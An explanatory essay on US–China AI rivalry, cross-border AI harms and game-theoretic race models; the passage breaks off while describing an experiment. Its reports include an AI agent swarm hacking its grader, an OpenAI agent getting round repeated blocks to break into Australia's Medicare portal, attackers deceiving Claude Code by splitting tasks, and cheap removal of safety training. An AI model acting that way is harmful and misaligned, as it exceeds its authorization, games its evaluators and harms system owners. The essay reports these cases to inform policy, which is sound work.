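# AI and Global Cooperation: Why Rivals Race, Why They May Need Common Rules, and What Past Agreements Show

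## The coordination problem and the claim that AI forces cooperation

A coordination problem arises when several parties acting separately end up worse off than if they had acted together. The textbook example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. Every captain would rather have a smaller catch than no fish at all, but each has reason to keep fishing while the others do. Many people who study or build advanced AI think its development poses the same kind of problem. A company or government might welcome more time to make its systems safe but hesitate to take it while a rival presses on. Some go further and argue that AI is a forcing case, a problem whose stakes are so high that governments have no acceptable way to act alone and are pushed to cooperate.

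In late 2026 a few developers in the United States and China lead the field. They build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main material input is compute, which means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run models. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies pursue frontier models with the best chips and mostly keep their designs secret. Chinese companies, which US-led restrictions bar from those chips, seek wide adoption of cheaper models that they release openly. They usually release these as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them.

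The Chinese and American governments both say that humans must stay in control of AI, but the American version of this principle is narrower. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi applies the principle to AI in general. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after a November meeting. He described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover the building of stronger models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how even this much would work.

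No binding agreement between the United States and China limits how fast or how far developers may advance frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two months later he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The White House and some leading companies have released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation.

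### The forcing-case argument

People reach the demand for joint action from different directions. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for a slower pace of development, although he runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting that pace. Advocates seldom write the underlying argument out in full. Put in order, it has four premises:

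1. The danger is shared. A serious failure of frontier AI would harm people in many countries, including the country whose developer caused it.
2. No state can remove the danger alone. However strictly a government controls its own developers, it remains exposed to what others build.
3. Competition worsens the danger. Fear that a rival will arrive first leads developers and states to move faster and take less care.
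4. The cost of failure exceeds the cost of agreeing. Whatever a state gives up by accepting common limits, it stands to lose more without them.

These four premises imply that governments have no acceptable way of acting alone. Some advocates conclude that governments ought to cooperate. Others predict that governments eventually will, because the situation leaves them no choice. This prediction holds only if governments also see their position correctly and manage to act on it, which the four premises do not establish.

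The claim of shared danger rests mostly on loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors. Amodei's example is an incident earlier in 2026 involving the developer OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the grader evaluating them, but the damage was small. Amodei, a single well-placed forecaster, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

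An externality is a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others, such as the harm a factory causes by polluting a river. Releasing an AI model too early may be another example, because the developer collects the revenue while much of the harm from an accident falls on people who never bought the product. Harm that falls only on others gives the developer little reason to stop, but some externalities are also shared dangers, and harm that reaches the developer or its own country gives it some reason. We therefore need evidence on how AI harms cross borders in practice and whether they come back to where they started.

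In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers whether one state could deal with the danger by itself, starting from the observation that many actors can build powerful AI. Whether somebody can misuse a model for a cyberattack then depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully that developer trained it. Strict rules in one country do not prevent a careless training run in another. They may also create a free rider. If most developers slowed down and the world became safer, a developer that kept going would benefit from the others' restraint and gain ground as well. How much one state can do alone also depends on how far its laws reach foreign models and on how concentrated compute is, since a state that controls most of the chips may be able to do more than this argument implies. How earlier agreements dealt with countries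 that stayed outside is also relevant.

Amodei writes that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. Wagman describes the same pressure between states. If American labs slow down and China continues at full speed, the United States may sacrifice a strategic advantage. If China holds its developers back while believing that American labs are secretly advancing, it has every reason to defect. Yet Amodei also says that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Competition could have either effect. Formal models of races can show when to expect each, and the conduct of companies and governments under pressure can show which has prevailed.

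The last premise weighs the harm of failing to agree against the drawbacks of agreeing, and people who invoke it tend to describe only the harm. An agreement may delay real benefits (Amodei himself expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years) and may mean letting inspectors into secret facilities. It also carries the risk that the other side cheats. Trump in effect rejects the premise. He has warned that efforts to regulate AI would help China, and ABC News quoted him as saying that the nation that leads on the technology "wins". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress toward global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, the perceived harm of failing to agree matters more than the actual harm, and the useful evidence is how governments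 responded to past accidents and alarms.

### Three kinds of cooperation

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to say what governments should cooperate on. "Cooperation" covers at least three activities, and people often mistake news about one for news about another.

Countries share technical rules when they test, label or secure AI systems in the same way, or accept each other's tests. The main obstacle is choosing the rule, because each party wants its own. Once a rule is in general use, most parties have little reason to abandon it, much as a manufacturer gains nothing by inventing its own electrical plug. This is less true of AI safety tests, which take time, so a company may be tempted to skimp on them.

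Sharing information means telling others about risks, research findings or accidents, which a government can do without delaying any training runs. For example, the United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would call for its use. The UN General Assembly also established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement across countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

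In mutual restraint, each party gives up something it could do and wants to do, on condition that the others give it up too. A shared limit on the pace of AI development is one example. Wagman proposes a conditional limit rather than a permanent one. The parties would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, and would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared.

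Real proposals combine these. Wagman's warning signs would require common methods of measurement and a flow of information before anyone could slow or stop development in response. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside companies, then adds common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally attempts global coordination. Still, the differences explain some apparent disagreements. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in the story ABC News carried that a formal US-China agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two leaders did not need to go that far because acknowledging the risks would already create political space. She is hopeful about dialogue but pessimistic about restraint, which is the subject of the forcing-case argument, at least in its strong form.

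### Two games and one table

Restraint is hard because each side must choose without knowing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers two simple models. Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either restrain themselves or race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. T is the value of racing while the other side restrains itself.

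| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint. A side that holds back alone gets 0, the worst result. Whether a side does better by holding back when the other does depends on T, the payoff for racing alone.

Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. A's expected payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p from restraint and Tp + 2(1 − p) from racing.

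If T is 5, racing is worth 5p + 2 − 2p, or 2 + 3p. This beats 4p by 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot exceed 1. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help here, because even if A is certain that B will not race, A does better by exploiting B's restraint.

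If T is 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is worth 4p, so it is better when p exceeds two thirds. If A thinks the odds of B's restraint are even, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A holds back. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a parable of Rousseau's. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) retells the parable, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so rivals who would both prefer mutual restraint can remain stuck in a race.

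For any T below 4, the required confidence is 2/(6 − T). It rises from two thirds at T = 3 to four fifths at T = 3.5, and approaches certainty as T nears 4. An agreement can therefore help by raising p or lowering T. Inspections raise p by making restraint visible, while penalties for cheating lower T, the value of racing alone. For example, a penalty worth 4 with an even chance of detection lowers T by an average of 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma above into the assurance game. Wagman asks for both when she writes that cheating should be sufficiently detectable and sufficiently costly.

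People disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Wagman's statement that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough of the other's restraint describes an assurance game. Babic and Wong explicitly choose the stag hunt, arguing that one country's use of a model does not use it up for others. This reasoning fits the economic benefits of AI better than it fits military advantage, where a lead is valuable because the other side lacks it. Someone who believes that the leading nation wins will set T at 5 or higher.

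The claim of shared danger also changes the payoff for racing alone. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and −5 if the racer loses control of its own system, and that the other payoffs stay the same. With a one-in-five chance of losing control, the average payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. With a one-in-twenty chance, the average is 4.5 and the dilemma remains. Two governments that disagree only about the probability of losing control can therefore be playing different games.

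The numbers are invented, and real rivals choose repeatedly and watch each other between choices. But the table also covers the case where only one side is worried. If A puts T at 3 and B puts it at 5, B races whatever A does. Once A knows this, it can get 0 by holding back alone or 2 by racing, so it races too.

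## How AI risks cross borders and escape national rules

The second premise of the forcing-case argument, that no state can remove the danger alone, depends on how AI harm crosses borders. It can do so in at least five ways. An AI system can act over the internet on foreign computers. People can misuse a model from abroad. A developer can publish its model's parameters, and a rival can copy a model's abilities without access to its parameters. Developers can also move themselves or their data centers to countries with looser rules. The evidence is strongest for systems acting over the internet and weakest for relocation, although companies often warn of it.

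### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI researchers were using an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. The model was working as an agent, choosing its own steps as it operated websites and software. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister released to parliament. It then went to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In the transcript *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which looked for ways around the blocks. The agent found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of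 internal files, obtained a list of others and wrote a test file to the server.

The portal held statistics, and OpenAI and the government found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The delay caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the government, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. OpenAI noticed only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review its agents' past activity. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a warning about that incident without knowing that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

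OpenAI finally sent an email on September 10 to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Stone points out that the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm on retainer, and that the deputy prime minister had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived.

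Albanese spoke to Altman, set up a taskforce and referred the matter to a parliamentary inquiry. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to appear before the inquiry. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney instead, apologized, and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

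Australia's Criminal Code already extends its computer offenses to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, but prosecution still looked difficult, mainly because intent would be hard to prove. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, for an act that perhaps nobody there directed or foresaw. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

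The Australian government had by then announced new legislation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A dedicated regulator could penalize AI companies that neglect their safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents "rapidly". The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offense, which would avoid the problem of intent because liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

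These duties would fall on frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A developer with no staff, customers or property there could ignore a fine. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia, with the explicit aim of gaining leverage over them. Better defense is the only remedy that works against intruders of any nationality. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that government departments had to urgently review their outdated computer systems.

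In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization, and Australia's cyber agency investigated, so there is little doubt about what happened. How often such incidents occur is much less clear because, as Stone notes, developers hold almost all the evidence. OpenAI is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and has already found attempted intrusions at other sites, including some that belong to the US government. These harms therefore also reach the country where they started, as the claim of shared danger requires. They have been small so far, and a disaster caused in this way is still only a prediction.

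### Misuse, published weights and copying

When an attacker abroad misuses a model, the victim's government may have no power over either the attacker or the model's developer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations worldwide and had broken into a few. The attackers told the model they worked for a security firm and split the job into harmless-looking pieces. ABC News notes that Anthropic restricts access to its models in China, but the restriction did not stop the attackers.

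There is good evidence that foreign attackers use frontier models. The evidence on how much the models help them is weaker, because nobody can observe what the same attackers would have managed without the models. The developer's own government has the most control over this misuse. It can require checks on customers, and the developer can close an account when it detects abuse.

This control ends when a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, because no government can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a model from the American company Meta for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Developers have since looked for protections that are harder to remove, and some leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is more expensive for an attacker to reverse.

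Open-weight models clearly spread across borders. ABC News reports that Chinese models have become more popular with American companies, even while the two governments accuse each other of bad faith. The harm these models cause is harder to measure than their spread, because developers have no log of what users do with a model on private hardware. The same privacy is a reason hospitals, companies and governments outside the two leading countries may want them. Views in Washington are also mixed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States needs to develop more open models of its own to counter China's.

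Distillation spreads a model's abilities even when its developer keeps the weights secret. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 training samples, most of them generated by its own reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from other developers. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale trial and error instead.

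DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to it, whereas a rival has to collect answers through accounts that the teacher's developer can limit or close. So distillation clearly works, but it is much less clear how much of any country's progress it explains, which is part of what Washington and Beijing are arguing about. The student may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, and it falls under the laws of the country where its own developer works. Strict rules for the teacher may therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability without containing it for long.

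### Do developers move to escape rules?

In August 2024 Kwon, the executive who later apologized in Sydney, wrote to a California senator that a proposed AI safety law would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so his prediction was never tested. Much of the evidence on relocation likewise consists of predictions by companies that would have had to obey the rule.

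Companies do delay products in some places. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, in July 2025 without offering it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk* notes that these places have stricter regulations and that OpenAI said it was working on access there. No laboratory or data center had to move, though people sometimes describe such episodes as AI leaving Europe.

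Economists have measured relocation more carefully in older industries. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed research on whether pollution rules drive factories abroad. They found small effects, mostly in a few polluting and energy-intensive industries. Other factors, such as transport costs and the quality of local workers, had more influence on location. The comparison with AI is loose because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet and leave its staff at home, while a cement maker cannot use a foreign kiln this way. But large data centers take a long time to build and need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

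Companies are building data centers in new countries, but cheap power, subsidies or nearby customers could explain this just as well as looser safety rules. Separating these causes would require comparing similar places before and after one of them tightened its rules, and few binding rules on frontier AI have been in force long enough for that. Large-scale relocation to escape safety rules is possible, but current evidence gives little reason to assume it.

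Whether a company can escape a law by moving depends on what the law covers. If it covers only training inside the country, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere, but if it covers everyone who sells there, the developer would also have to give up its customers in that country.

Fear that companies will relocate can weaken rules even if none do. Chatham House argues that middle powers, the countries less influential than the United States and China, are less willing to govern AI strictly because they worry about access to frontier technology. Australia is taking a similar risk. A company with a research center there has more reason to obey Australian law, but the government also has more to lose if the company leaves.

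### Whose effort counts

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose effort supplies them. A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. A stable climate depends on the total effort of all countries, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the virus could return to other countries as long as it survived in one. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Defense against an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one country's successful deflection is enough to protect everyone.

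The incentives differ too. A country that can deflect an asteroid has good reason to do so even if nobody helps. When the result depends on countries' total effort, each is tempted to let others do the work. When it depends on the country that does least (a weakest-link good), countries are in an assurance game, in which each gains from doing its part if it expects all the others to do theirs.

Misuse comes close to a weakest-link problem. An attacker who needs a certain level of ability can look for the least guarded model that has it, so guarding two or three other models well protects nobody. Open-weight release is a similar problem because one developer can make an ability available to everyone. Distillation is too, if a rival can copy whichever strong model is least protected against it.

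The nuisance from badly controlled agents is more like pollution because it depends on everyone's combined effort. Stone observes that even a failed intrusion creates work for a security team, and this work grows with the number of attempts, whoever makes them. Safety research depends partly on the best single effort. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to keep agents within their instructions, every other laboratory can use it. But each still has to adopt the method, and the slowest to do so may cause an accident.

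Loss of control looks like a weakest-link problem because one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster, but every other developer's risk also adds to the total. Suppose ten developers each have some independent yearly risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), where each p is one developer's risk. If nine developers each have a 1% risk and a careless tenth has a 10% risk, that chance is about 18%.

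| Risk at each of the nine | Risk at the tenth | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 17.8% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.9% |

If the nine developers each become ten times safer, the total annual risk falls only from 17.8% to 10.8%. If the tenth alone does so, it falls further, to 9.6%. Even if the nine were perfectly safe, the risk would still be 10% a year. Over a decade at constant rates, making the nine ten times safer would still leave a 68% chance of a disaster, down from 86%.

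The nine developers' improvement still removes 7 percentage points of risk, compared with 7.8 if the tenth developer did not exist and none in a pure weakest-link problem. The second premise of the forcing-case argument therefore holds in a modest form, which is that a government that controls only the nine can reduce the risk to its people but cannot make them safe. This does not support the stronger claim that national rules are pointless without a global agreement.

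The result also assumes that the tenth developer does not react. If it responded to the others slowing down by rushing to overtake them, and this raised its own risk from 10% to 17%, the entire gain would vanish. It is also doubtful that the developers' failures are independent. Developers use similar methods and learn from one another, so one overlooked flaw could cause several to fail together.

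### How much one or two governments could cover

The example doesn't specify where the tenth developer is. If it is American, the United States can regulate it without other countries' consent. According to Chatham House, the leading developers, chip suppliers and data center operators are overwhelmingly American or Chinese. It concludes that Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home.

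This is a serious objection to the claim that only a global agreement will work. The last row of the table could also describe a case in which two governments bring nine developers, including the careless one, down to 0.1% each, while one ordinary developer elsewhere stays at 1%. Total risk would be 1.9%, about a tenth of what it was, without the other 190 or so countries signing anything. A regulator would do better to find the most dangerous developer than to persuade more countries to sign an agreement.

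The objection holds best for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make and data centers that are difficult to hide. Control over chips also gives some governments influence beyond their borders, which the United States already uses through its export controls. But each of the two governments can regulate only its own developers and remains exposed to what the other's developers do. The concentration of the industry therefore means that fewer parties need to agree, but they still need an agreement. Both governments must also want to act, which Trump's resistance to regulation makes doubtful for now.

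The concentration of AI development among a few developers offers less protection once a model's abilities are no longer new. After developers publish a capable model, or rivals distill one, people who could not have afforded to train it can misuse those abilities. The two governments' rules could therefore cover most of the danger from the next generation of models but much less of the danger from the previous one.

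Governments of large markets can make foreign companies follow their rules too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people refuse to have their data used for training. A company is most likely to apply such changes worldwide when keeping separate versions would be expensive. According to Chatham House, the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules to other markets, has yet to appear in AI. This may be partly because companies can often switch off a feature of an online AI service in individual countries.

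A law about products on sale would not have prevented the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. To regulate a model like this, a government has to let companies sell in its market only if they follow its rules for training and testing. Australia's planned duties to accept independent checks and report incidents are a step toward this. But Australia has only about 27 million people, so a developer that disliked the terms could leave. Refusing the same terms from the United States or the European Union would be much harder.

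## How competition between AI companies reduces caution

One careless developer can account for most of the danger, as in the earlier example of ten developers. It is not obvious why a company would be careless, since causing a disaster would probably ruin it. One explanation, from formal models of AI races, is that precautions take time, so a company that takes them may lose to one that does not.

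### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the founding model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so skipping precautions raises its score. The team with the highest score wins the race by building its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

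Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities (the risk changes if they do not) and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only with a safety level below s − D. It has two options:

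1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up gets s(1 − e) on average.
2. It can overtake with a safety level just below s − D. It then succeeds with about that probability, so it gets about s − D.

The runner-up gains by overtaking when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its place with a safety level of D/e, but if it is any more cautious, the runner-up has a reason to overtake. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still keep its place. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

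If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5 instead, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 in this second case, the runner-up would overtake it, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. When the leader's safety is 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake.

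D/e is the most caution the leader can maintain, but teams with e below 1 can also settle at lower levels. With the same lead and e at 0.5, a leader with a safety level of 0.3 and a runner-up at 0.1 would both stay there, because the leader would lose its place by becoming safer and the runner-up would do worse by cutting its safety further. The leader ends up at D/e if teams start out careful and gradually cut their precautions in response to each other, which is how Armstrong and colleagues suggest a real race might go.

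More teams make the race closer. If n teams have capabilities spread at random between 0 and some maximum μ, the leader's average lead is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is less than e, the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ at 0.5 and e at 1, the risk is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The leader in this model knows the risk exactly and would rather be safe, but takes it because a rival is close behind.

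The model assumes that a team can always trade safety for speed at the same rate and that one team wins everything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the trade differently, with companies dividing limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Dividing the same industry among more companies again shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to lose on average from building AGI, because each would lose more by leaving the race to the others.

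### Three laboratories and a common rule

These results show the direction of the effect, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate its size by comparing a race with a common rule that limits every competitor at once. In its model, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs together, they take 69 months and the probability is about 6%.

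In the model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. The rule drastically cuts this share, from 50% to 0.06%. Capability still advances, largely because the labs' total compute doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best share is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

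Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H) (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). A lab accepts another month of delay only if this removes enough hazard. Under a common rule, the required reduction is just the discount rate r, the cost of receiving profits a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab requires more for two reasons:

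- *Shared hazard.* A catastrophe would destroy the business of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It therefore requires three times as large a reduction, or 0.75%. This is an externality.
- *The contest for the prize.* Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of becoming the commercial leader. Leadership is worth nothing extra to the industry as a whole, since some lab will win it anyway, but it is worth a great deal to the winner. This adds 7.5%.

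A racing lab requires Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. A κ of 0.075 means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With that κ, N = 3 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

The contest is thus the main factor in the racing lab's calculation, but its share of the extra risk depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33% of their compute on research and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If labs counted the full hazard of their own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard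 also gives three times as much weight to winning. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25% probability of catastrophe.

| | Race with 75% risk | Race with 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the extra risk due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

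At the lower risk level, each lab's disregard for other labs' losses matters slightly more than the contest for the prize. A policy that only made the prize less attractive would still leave labs ignoring those losses.

All these inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and sets κ to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it cannot show that real companies are in one. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted losses push labs in the model past the 50% share even without a contest.

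Gan also calculates that if one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two still compete with each other and cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule brings. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each could gain by speeding up again. Rivals may even respond to a little restraint by speeding up, which happens when the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway.

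Complete openness slows the race as much as a common rule does. If every lab published its findings about capability at once, they would all share the same frontier and none could get ahead. With three labs, one lab's extra research would bring the end of the takeoff period forward for everyone by a third as much as the same effort from all three, and would add a third as much hazard. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab would weigh them just as the whole industry does.

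Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model also treats catastrophe only as a loss of control, so it leaves out misuse, which becomes easier when developers publish AI models. The result is better understood as an explanation of why secrecy intensifies a race than as an argument for releasing everything.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could still make companies spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would offset part of the gain by raising their research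 share to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. If a common rule on research were added to the same safety effort, the risk would be 4%.

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it, but real companies can watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race forever when this danger is low, but when it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and two selfish companies can pace themselves without any government.

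In between, both racing and pacing are possible, as in the assurance game. The danger depends on whichever company is ahead, so a company that pauses while its rival races gives up profit without making anyone safer. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and companies are more patient, and harder when capabilities are hidden. Competition therefore doesn't always defeat caution, even among companies that care only about profit, but those companies must believe that the danger is high and that it threatens them too.

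### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A game had at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

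A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything earned in the game. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who made none would win outright, with only a 10% risk of losing the earnings. Players therefore had a good reason to make an unsafe move even in the group with the highest maximum risk.

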